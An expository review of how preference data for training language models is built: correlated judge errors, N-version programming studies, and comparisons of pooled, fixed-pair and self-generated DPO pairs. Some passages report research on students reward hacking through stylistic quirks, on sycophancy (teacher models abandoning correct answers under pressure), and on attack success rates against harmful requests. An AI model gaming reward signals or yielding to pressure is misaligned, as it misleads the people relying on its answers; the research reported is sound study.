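If the 17 models in UltraFeedback's pool had all served as judges, and their errors had a correlation of 0.4 (a figure chosen for illustration, not measured on a real panel), together they would count as $17/7.4$, or about 2.3, independent votes. Adding more judges like these could not raise that number above 2.5, because $k_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$. Just three of them would be equivalent to 1.7 independent votes. Five judges with a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to 3.6, so a developer with money for more judges might do better to look for ones whose errors are less correlated.

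The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate and equally similar to one another, and it covers only errors that vary. Averaging does not remove a bias that every judge shares, such as a preference for answers with web links, and Arbuzov treats such biases separately. In his example, twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would, but averaging them cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. Such a panel would give much the same verdict if asked again, whether or not that verdict was correct.

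The classic result for votes is the Condorcet jury theorem. It assumes that each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of 3, 80% in a group of 17, and 98% in a group of 101.

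All of this improvement depends on the judges voting independently. If the 101 judges always vote alike, their majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge. Hedden and Raghavan consider independence implausible for both people and algorithms, because people share a culture and its biases, and algorithms tend to learn from overlapping data.

### Why separate work fails in the same places

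Engineers once hoped that programmers working separately would make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter selects the majority output. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct programs outvote the faulty one. The method is attractive for aircraft and nuclear reactors, where a failure could be disastrous. It has drawn new interest because language models have made extra versions inexpensive to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

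Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and checked them against a version they had great confidence in.

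Of the 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer also forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

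In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They acknowledged that the experiment covered only one small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. The experiment showed that calculations that assume programs fail independently can greatly overstate the benefit of voting, but it did not show that voting is useless.

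The mathematics behind this had appeared a year earlier. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, supposed that the programmers really do work separately, but that some inputs are harder than others. Let $h(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability $h(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

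$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[h^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[h]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(h)$$

Independence would give only the first term. The second is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, each condition being equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, not 25%, because they are always tossed under the same condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

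Small departures of this sort matter when the goal is extreme reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, five versions would be enough to bring the risk of failure below one in a billion if they failed independently. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

The study by Toups and colleagues offers some support for difficulty as a cause. On one dataset of faces, joint failures were more common where human annotators disagreed about the emotion. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists failed together more, relative to chance, than two models did. But difficulty wasn't the whole explanation, because all three commercial systems mislabeled some faces that people found easy to label. For difficulty alone to account for the results, about a quarter of the items would have to be roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

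Uneven difficulty causes a problem for a panel of judges. Suppose each judge is right on 60% of pairs overall. On 80% of the pairs, each judge is right 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because the worse answer sounds more expert, and on those each judge is right only 20% of the time.

| Judges voting | All pairs equally hard: majority right | Some pairs misleading: majority right overall | Majority right on the misleading pairs |
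|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 10% |
| 17 | 80% | 77% | 0.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The correlation between two judges' errors in this example is only 0.17, and with up to 17 judges, overall accuracy is almost as high as Condorcet's theorem predicts. On the misleading pairs, however, adding two more judges always makes the label less reliable, because most judges are wrong on those pairs and a larger panel is more likely to vote as most judges would. A developer who checks only the panel's average accuracy would miss this decline. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software, where adding versions makes the vote less reliable on inputs that more than half of programmers would get wrong.

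### A candidate set is not a panel

The gains discussed so far come from combining opinions. A candidate set can instead expose a flaw as long as one answer lacks it and a judge notices the difference. Nobody averages the answers, so they don't have to be good on average or outvote one another.

If a flaw appears in 90% of a pool's answers, the chance that at least one of four independent answers lacks it is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. If either all four have the flaw or none do, that chance is 10%, and even the flawless sets can't reveal the flaw because they contain no flawed answer for comparison. Correlation therefore reduces the share of candidate sets that could reveal the flaw from 34% to zero, without changing the average quality of the answers.

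Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning fits this case well. If $h(x)$ is the chance that an answer to prompt $x$ has the flaw, the variance of $h(x)$ across prompts is $r\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the flaw's overall frequency and $r$ is the correlation that reduces the number of informative pairs.

The effective number of votes does not carry over from judges to candidate answers. Seventeen judges with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 2.3 votes, but the chance that 17 answers with the same correlation include a clean one depends on how the flaw is distributed across prompts. Treating them as 2.3 independent answers would put that chance at 21.5%. If the answers either all have the flaw or all lack it on 40% of prompts, and are independent on the rest, the correlation is still 0.4 but the chance is 54%. If the flaw's frequency instead varies smoothly from prompt to prompt (following a beta distribution),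 the same correlation gives about 36%. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture how programs fail together, and they were right about candidate sets, where it is necessary to count how often every answer has the flaw.

The difference matters when choosing models, because a model may be worth having in the pool as a writer even if it would add nothing to the panel of judges. Suppose a model is mediocre overall but is the only one that gives correct advice on washing wool. On a panel of 17 judges it would be outvoted sixteen to one, but as a writer it could supply the only good candidate answer, which a competent judge could then pick out.

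More candidates also give a judge more chances to overrate one. Arbuzov applies the winner's curse, an idea from auctions that the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. If four answers are equally good and a judge's scoring errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the winning score is about 1.0 point too high on average. With 17 answers, it is about 1.8 points too high. A large and varied candidate set is more likely to contain the good answer, but it is also more likely to contain a bad one that the judge overrates. Averaging the scores of several judges can reduce the random part of that error, but not a bias they all share.

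One of Hedden and Raghavan's arguments against monoculture, about missing alternatives, does apply to the writers. They consider people who repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop trying it and never learn that it is better. One unlucky run can turn everyone away from the better option if they all see the same record, whereas groups that keep separate records each have their own chance to find it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely to leave society wrong about which option is better.

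The same thing could happen in preference training. If the first few judges dislike a one-line condolence note, training makes such notes rarer, and later judges don't get the chance to choose one. Developers who reuse each other's data and answers then inherit the same gap. Hedden and Raghavan add that a little randomness or variety of taste is often enough to keep people exploring. Sampling from a language model supplies some randomness, but four samples may all be the same long, warm letter in different words.

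## The view that a varied pool of models is protection enough

If one model tends to write the same letter four times, the obvious way to get a wider range of answers is to ask more models. People who favour a varied pool also argue that it keeps a model's quirks from predicting the labels. Every model has quirks, such as putting headings over everything or restating the question before answering it. If a model that habitually uses headings writes all the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones, headings predict the label. A student (the model under training) can then lower its loss by writing headings, whether or not they had anything to do with why the answers were better. Once that model also writes some of the rejected answers, and models with other habits appear on both sides, headings no longer predict the label, and the student has to learn what made the chosen answers better.

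Cui and colleagues designed UltraFeedback with variety in mind. They included large and small models from the same family, and gave each model a randomly drawn principle to follow when answering, such as one about honesty, so that even a single model's behaviour would vary. But a pool is expensive, because many models have to write answers and a judge has to score them. The delta learning hypothesis implies that developers need neither the pool nor the judge.

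### Two fixed models instead of a pool

Geng and colleagues state the hypothesis in terms of $\mu(x,y)$, the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by whatever standard the developer cares about. They propose that in some natural pairs, the chosen answer is no better than what the student can already produce, so imitating it would be useless or harmful, yet preference training on the pair raises the student's quality above that of the chosen answer. In their hypothesis, the student learns from the difference between the two answers, called the delta.

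In their simplest test, $\mu$ was the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 of them on average. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. Reversing the labels cut the number to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1. So a student can go far beyond its data. This result also illustrates what advocates of pooling fear, since a difference of one heading per pair came to dominate the model's writing.

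Geng and colleagues then removed the pool from the Tülu 3 recipe. They kept its prompts and its 8-billion-parameter student, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. The student's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, against 63.0 with the original data, which had required much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judging. GPT-4o rated the original chosen answers higher, at 4.44 out of 5 on average against 3.98 for the small model's, but using them hadn't given the student a higher average. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the new pairs, and relabelling the pairs with its preferences lowered the student's average slightly, to 62.9. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) had already found little overall difference between UltraFeedback pairs drawn only from the highest-scoring models, the middle ones, or the lowest-scoring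 ones.

Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. But training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model left it worse than before. Geng and colleagues suspect that both answers were so much better than the student's own that DPO, which lowered the probability of both, suppressed good behaviour.

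They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Think of the student and the two teachers as arrows of length one, and of the truth as another arrow. Let $\alpha$ be how closely a model's arrow points towards the truth (1 is perfect), and let $e$ be the part of the arrow that points elsewhere, which represents its errors. With subscripts 0 for the student, $c$ for the chosen teacher and $r$ for the rejected one, training improves the student if

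$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle \;>\; 0$$

and if there are enough dimensions and the training is of suitable length. The first term is the useful signal, and it depends only on the gap between the teachers, however poor both are. The second does harm when the chosen teacher has more of the student's own errors than the rejected teacher has. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, this rarely matters in a space of many dimensions. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

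Real models don't err in random directions relative to one another, especially when they share ancestors or training data. The cancellation argument from the reward model also applies in the theorem. An error that both teachers have to the same degree drops out of $e_c - e_r$, so training doesn't change the student's share of it, and the student improves for other reasons.

*Olmo 3* used fixed pairs for its reasoning models partly out of necessity, because too few open models exposed their reasoning to make much of a pool. Further fine-tuning on reasoning from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but training on the same text paired with much weaker reasoning from Qwen3 0.6B made it better. For the ordinary chat model, *Olmo 3* tested both kinds of data. Fixed pairs raised the benchmark average from 51.9 to 57.6, the best version of the judged pool raised it to 57.4, and the two together raised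 it to 60.4. About two thirds of the gain over fixed pairs alone came from one benchmark, a collection of varied reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, so describing the methods as "complementary" may overstate the result. Still, there was no reason to choose between them, and *Olmo 3* used both.

### How much one quirk gives away

Curci and colleagues gave the argument for pooling its most exact form. They imagine a classifier that sees only one feature $f$ of each answer, say whether it has headings ($f=1$) or not ($f=0$), and has to guess which answer was chosen. It picks the answer with headings, or tosses a coin if both or neither have them. Its accuracy is

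$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_c) > f(y_r)\big) + \tfrac12\, P\big(f(y_c) = f(y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. For a spurious feature the accuracy ought to be one half. Headings may appear in any number of answers, as long as they don't help anyone guess the label.

Now let one model write all the chosen answers, with headings in a share $p_c$ of them, and another write all the rejected answers, with headings in a share $p_r$. If the two write independently, the classifier wins outright with probability $p_c(1-p_r)$, and the features tie with probability $p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)$. Adding half the ties to the wins gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r)$. If the rejected model is the one that likes headings, the classifier can simply guess the other way, so in general

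$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

More data doesn't help, because the gap between two fixed models is the same in the millionth pair as in the first. (The independence assumption turns out to be unnecessary. The share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has headings, minus the share in which only the rejected one has them, is always $p_c - p_r$, however strongly the answers are correlated.)

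The average over a whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose one model uses headings in 90% of its maths answers and 30% of its coding answers, and the other does the reverse. If half the prompts are maths and half are coding, both models use headings 60% of the time, and the classifier does no better than chance. But a student can easily tell maths from code, and within each subject the use of headings predicts the label 80% of the time.

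With a pool, the models behind the two answers change from pair to pair, and the single gap becomes an average:

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\big|\,\text{average of } (p_c - p_r) \text{ over all pairs}\,\big|$$

If the judge decides on quality alone and the feature is unrelated to quality, positive and negative gaps cancel and the accuracy returns to one half. The table shows this for two invented models, A with headings in 90% of its answers and B with headings in 30%.

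| Who writes the chosen answer | Headings in chosen answers | Headings in rejected answers | Accuracy from headings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| A in three pairs out of four | 75% | 45% | 65% |
| A and B equally often | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Two models are enough for the cancellation if they are evenly matched and a judge picks each one's answer about half the time. A hundred models would not guarantee it if fifty of them always wrote the chosen answers. The proof supports having models swap between writing chosen and rejected answers, and a pool is one way to do that. Taking both answers from the same model removes the gap between generators, which is one reason some safety researchers prefer it.

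### What happened when they trained on the pairs

To test this, Curci and colleagues took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge rated answers from many models. They kept the prompts and regenerated the answers with five fixed pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, always preferring the larger model's answer. Each student trained for 1,000 steps of 128 answer pairs, with a form of DPO that divides an answer's score by its length. The usual learning rates often damaged students trained on the fixed pairs, so the researchers also tried lower rates for those pairs to keep the comparison fair.

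OLMo 2 1B started with an average of 38.75% on four benchmarks. The original data raised this by 4.80 points, while the fixed pairs changed it by an average of −0.14 points, with results from −0.88 to +0.67. Six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved with the original data. With answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, three of them improved less and three got worse.

Answer length does not seem to fully explain the problem. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 4B over 0.6B pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters, and in 87% of the Gemma 2 27B over 9B pairs, with a median difference of 723. In the original data, it was longer 55% of the time, with a median difference of 64. But the OLMo 2 pairs had no such gap (the 7B model's answer was longer than the 1B model's in 48% of cases), and they were still no better than the others for OLMo 2 1B.

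The researchers described each answer to a set of grade-school maths problems by 11 formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols that mark a final answer, but left out length. A simple classifier then used these features to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. For one pair of models it reached an AUROC of 83%, meaning that it ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair it reached 100%. Students trained on fixed model pairs also scored the chosen answer above the rejected one more often than students trained on the other kind of data. The difference was about 27%, but there was no matching gain on benchmarks.

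Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, and style probably plays a part. But they did not remove the style features and retrain, so the causal link is an inference. The gap in training accuracy could also come from how consistent the labels are. A rule that always prefers the bigger model gives more consistent labels than a judge does, and consistent labels are easier to learn whatever they are based on.

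The comparison with the original data also doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because that data had more generators, different ones, and a judge. Another experiment comes closer. It sorted nine generators into three tiers by their benchmark scores and, instead of using a judge, always preferred the answer from the higher tier. The table gives the average change on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

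| Student | Five fixed pairs (average) | Nine generators, no judge | Original pool and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four students gained from the extra generators, but the gains closed only 16% to 39% of the gap to the judged data. Much of the improvement was in following precise instructions. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points there but lost 3.1 on grade-school maths. Compared with each student's best fixed pair instead of the average one, the nine generators did better for only two students, by 0.13 and 0.36 points, though nobody would know in advance which pair would be best.

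This was a weak version of the treatment. The three models in the top tier wrote only chosen answers, the three in the bottom tier wrote only rejected ones, and the middle tier wrote both. Averaged over the three kinds of pairing, about two thirds of any gap in style between the top and bottom tiers would remain between the chosen and rejected answers. The ranking rule also changed between conditions, from model size to benchmark scores, so variety wasn't the only difference here either. None of the students had more than 8 billion parameters. Curci and colleagues expect the mechanism to hold for larger models because the proofs don't depend on size, but the proofs don't establish how much it would harm a large model.

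### A larger pool gives a mixed verdict

Geng and colleagues found that fixed pairs matched a judged pool, but Curci and colleagues found that they did much worse. One possible explanation is that the fixed pairs were too good for the student. In the three pairings that made OLMo 2 1B worse, even the model that wrote the rejected answers was better at grade-school maths than the student, so training may have pushed the student away from good answers. But one of those three pairs, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, helped Qwen2 1.5B more than any other fixed pair did, so this can't be the full explanation.

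*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger comparison, with a pool of 30 models from 12 families and the same student that Geng and colleagues had used. With DPO, always preferring Qwen3 32B's answer to Qwen3 0.6B's did best of all the methods, raising the average score on four benchmarks by 13.7 points. UltraFeedback's method, which pairs the best of four random answers with one of the other three, raised it by 3.6. But pairing the best of all 30 answers with the worst raised it by 11.1. This suggests that the main problem with the usual pooled data is that the paired answers are too close in quality.

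The same fixed pair was the worst choice for training a separate reward model. It improved the score on a standard test by 10.0 points, compared with 27.8 for pairs drawn from the pool at random. Its advantage also shrank sharply under IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the pairs, as one would expect from Curci's formula. A reward model trained only on answers from two Qwen models may have learned just to tell those two apart, which is of little use for scoring answers from other models. A strong contrast can therefore outweigh the quirks for DPO on common tasks, but a reward model that must score many kinds of answers needs the variety.

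### Quirks that come with strength

A feature's effect cancels out across a pool only if the feature is unrelated to quality, and some quirks are related to it. If stronger models consistently write longer answers, a fair judge who ignores length will still choose the longer answer more often than not. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this case and describe it as a property of the model population that does not necessarily improve as the pool grows.

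In Olmo 3's fixed-pair data, for example, before any filtering, one chosen answer in five was at least 564 tokens (word pieces) longer than its rejected partner. In the data from the judged pool of 23 models, the figure was 538, so pooling barely reduced the gap. This may be partly due to the judge's bias toward long answers, and partly because the developers used weak models to increase contrast, which makes it more predictable which models end up on which side. Steps that make a pool's data more instructive can therefore reduce the role-swapping that was supposed to protect against shared blind spots.

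Sycophancy seems to behave similarly. Blank and colleagues measured how often nine teacher models gave up a correct answer under pressure, and found that larger models often had higher rates. They then trained 15 students on different pairs of these teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Training on Olmo 3's judged pool alone also made the student more sycophantic than it was before DPO, though by less than half as much as training on the full dataset did. They attribute this to a judge's tendency to choose answers from capable models, which tend to be sycophantic.

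This does not always happen. The official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data came from a judged pool, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that data with ones from the fixed Qwen3 pair, the sycophancy rate more than doubled. They recommend using a judge and a large pool to keep the chosen and rejected answers similarly sycophantic. This is fair advice, since a pool reduces the problem even where it doesn't remove it.

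A quirk that is more common in stronger models is easier to deal with when developers know what to look for. The Olmo developers handled length by discarding chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. But when Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible for it, the student model remained as sycophantic as before.

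### A flaw found in every model

When every model in the pool recommends hot water for wool, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are both 1, the gap is zero, and $\text{Acc}_f$ is exactly one half. Curci and colleagues want this score for spurious features such as headings, which should carry no information about the label. But here it means that the student learns nothing from the data about the bad advice. They don't require that features the student should learn, such as correctness and safety, carry some information about the label, so a dataset could pass their test perfectly because all its responses share the same flaw.

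This can happen even when a flaw isn't universal. In the earlier example with hot water in 95% of answers, the classifier would be right 50.95% of the time, or 50.19% at a correlation of 0.8. Adding more models with the same misconception doesn't change either figure.

Some training results suggest that a student can improve on a failure that both answers share. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports training a student with DPO on pairs of answers, all written by one model, to 3,500 maths problems. Even when both answers were wrong, the student's score rose above its starting point of about 71.1%. But it also rose when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right, and all four combinations of right and wrong answers ended between 71.9% and 73.0%. The student was therefore mostly learning something other than which final answers were correct. Better reasoning habits might raise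 a maths score without any pair marking the right answer, but it's hard to see how they would teach a model facts about wool.

A varied pool helps if at least one model lacks the flaw. If only one of UltraFeedback's 17 models gave correct advice on washing wool, a random draw of four would include it for about 24% of prompts. If the judge's scores didn't reflect the difference, that model's answer would enter the final pair about half the times it was drawn, and would be rejected as often as chosen. Generating the candidates together is a more direct way than adding models to produce a missing alternative, such as the one-line condolence note, because one long, warm letter can be made to reduce the chance of another (negatively correlated sampling).

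## The view that pairs should come from a single model

The opposite view is that both answers should come from the model being trained. If that model answers the rug question twice, its habits, such as headings or a chatty opening, are about as likely to appear in one answer as in the other, so they do little to predict which answer the judge will choose. The two answers should then differ mostly in quality. Training also acts on things the model actually writes. If the model recommends hot water in one answer out of three, making those answers less likely is useful, whereas making GPT-4o's phrasing less likely does little for a model that never used it.

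Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that makes the argument more exact. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the frequency of answer $y$ among the chosen answers to a prompt, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ its frequency among the rejected ones. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent of each other and training reaches its optimum, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

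With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. Suppose the answers differ only in whether they have headings, which appear in 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones. At the optimum, the odds that the model uses headings are about 3,300 times higher than before training. Real training stops far short of that but pushes in the same direction. If headings are equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the model's use of them doesn't change.

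### Safer models from their own answers

The main evidence for this view comes from safety training. Wang and colleagues took six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and fine-tuned them on 100,000 examples, half of them from a safety dataset. They then ran DPO with 10,000 prompts, varying where the answers came from.

In the single-model recipe, the model answered each prompt several times and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. In the pooled recipes, the reward model picked from the answers of all six models, or of those six plus GPT-4o and four larger open models. Three other recipes always rejected the model's own answer and preferred one from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the answers people had preferred in the original dataset. For comparison, the researchers also trained on that dataset's human-labelled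 pairs.

The recipe made little difference on general tasks. Each model's average score on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks varied by at most two percentage points across recipes, and models trained on their own answers did about as well as the others.

The safety results varied much more. Wang and colleagues trained models on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset and tested each one on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and each 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate, so lower is safer.

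| Chosen and rejected answers | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the model itself | 14.3% | 1–29% |
| Both from the 11-model pool | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Both from the six-model pool | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o over the model itself | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| Larger open model over the model itself | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| Human-preferred answer over the model itself | 56.5% | 31–69% |

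Each of the six models had the lowest rate with its own answers, and both pools did better than all three recipes that always rejected the model's own answer. The pattern was similar with prompts from HH-RLHF.

The gap of about 40 points between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but the single model's advantage over the pools is less certain. With 100 requests per model, a difference such as Qwen2's 27% against 30% means little by itself, though all six models differ in the same direction. A cruder measure, which counts replies that lack stock refusal phrases, reverses the order: the 11-model pool tied with the model's own answers in one case and beat them in the other five, averaging 36% against 54%. GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide, because a model can refuse in unusual words, or apologise and then help anyway, but the case for a single model over a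 judged pool depends on choosing that measure.

### When a simple classifier can tell the answers apart

Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained with the worst recipes learned to recognise surface features instead of safe behaviour. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but the model remained unsafe. The loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high when both answers came from the model itself.

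Training can easily reach a tiny loss if an author's style shows in every word. With $\beta = 0.1$, a loss of 0.01 on a pair means the log-probabilities of its two answers have moved apart by 46. If each answer is 200 tokens long, this requires a change of only about 12% in the probability of each token.

To see how different the two groups of answers were, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of an answer to predict whether it was chosen or rejected. When one group came from GPT-4o, the classifier scored nearly all the chosen answers close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0. When both groups were the model's own answers, the scores overlapped. Curci and colleagues later found similarly clear separation between fixed pairs of generators.

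Wang and colleagues also compared the classifier's loss with the attack success rate across six models and seven datasets. The safest models were trained on datasets whose answers the classifier could separate only moderately well. Models trained on datasets whose answers it could barely separate were somewhat less safe, perhaps because the labels carried too little information about safety.

Easy separation is therefore a useful warning sign that takes little effort to check before training. But the evidence is a correlation across datasets that also differed in other ways, including that no judge had labelled the most separable ones. A classifier can also separate the two groups for a good reason, such as when every chosen answer refuses a harmful request and every rejected one complies, so someone who finds near-perfect separation still has to work out what is causing it.

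The obvious shortcuts don't explain these results, so if the model was using one, it was subtler. Wang and colleagues took a version of the data that paired human-preferred answers with a model's own, which had led to a 51% attack success rate. Matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers brought the rate to 49%, and matching their relevance to the prompt brought it to 53%. Cleaning up stray formatting raised it to 60%.

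A simpler explanation for part of the harm may be that some recipes always reject the model's own answer, even when it is a good refusal. Two recipes used the same human-preferred answers as the chosen ones. Pairing them with answers that people had rejected led to an average attack success rate of 25.7%. Pairing them with the trained model's own answers led to 56.5%, and the rate was higher for all six models. Because the chosen answers were the same, their quality can't explain the difference. The cause could be either the mismatch in sources or the rejection of good refusals, and the experiment doesn't separate them. It does suggest that a model's own words aren't essential, since the pairs with human labels contained none of them and did about as well as the pools.

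### Own answers against other models' answers

For general helpfulness, the better source of pairs seems to depend on how good the model already is. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models either on UltraFeedback's pooled answers or on the models' own answers to the same prompts, and used the same preference model to label both. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares a model's replies with reference replies and a correction reduces the advantage of long replies.

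| Model | Before DPO | After pooled answers | After own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from the pool, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from the pool. But after a first round of training on the pool, Zephyr reached 33.3% with a second round on its own answers and only 23.8% with a second round on pooled answers. It did worse when the first round used its own answers, whichever source came second.

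Sun and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from varied answers early on and from high-quality answers later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than the pool's but less varied. In the first round, these helped about as little as Zephyr's own answers had, which suggests that Zephyr needed more variety. After Zephyr had trained on the pool's answers for a round, Llama-3's helped much more. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest having the judge compare the model's answers with the pool's and using the pool's while those win more often. The rule failed in one of Zephyr's three cases. UltraFeedback's pool dates from 2023, so Llama-3's own answers were often better, and a newer pool might have helped Llama-3 more.

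*InCo-DPO* (2025) describes a similar split. A Mistral base model learned more from pairs written by the much larger Qwen2.5 72B than from its own, but versions of Llama-3 and Gemma 2 that already followed instructions well did better with their own.

The task matters too. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B did better with its own answers than with the pool's on maths and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 percentage points, but worse on creative writing and recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. These figures are rough because each covers only part of one benchmark. Overall, the two sources were almost level, at 27.3% for the model's own answers and 27.9% for the pool's. An equal mix of the two, with the same total number of pairs, gave 29.4%. Mixing helped a version of Tülu 3 more, reaching 20.6% against 15.2% and 14.2% for the separate sources. Pan and colleagues got a similar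 benefit by generating only 10% of the data with the trained model, which raised its win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. The same step added only about two points when the chosen answers were poor.

In *CroCo*, a multilingual experiment, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) make a stronger claim for using a model's own answers. They sampled 64 answers per prompt from EuroLLM 9B, chose the one that a reward model scored highest, and rejected one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. The trained model beat the original in 10 of 14 comparisons across seven languages. The gains were smaller when a 3-billion-parameter model called aya wrote the answers, which the researchers attributed to the answers coming from a different model. But aya had scored below EuroLLM in every language, so its answers were probably also worse. The difference was small too. When the model was trained on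 all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.4 points with EuroLLM's answers and 0.2 with aya's.

The strongest recent result against this view concerns rejected answers. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer, and only the source of the rejected answers changed. All the chosen answers passed their tests, and all the rejected ones failed at least one. In each of 18 combinations, training with a smaller model's wrong answers worked better than training with the model's own. The 14-billion-parameter model got 63.3% of solutions right when trained with mistakes from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, against 59.7% with its own. Smaller models' mistakes also worked better for maths.

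One possible reason is that a capable model's mistakes are often near misses. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number gets the main idea wrong, while one that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, fails only when every number is negative. Rejecting the second program also discourages most of what a correct program does. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues got better results when they picked rejected answers that the student was less likely to write.

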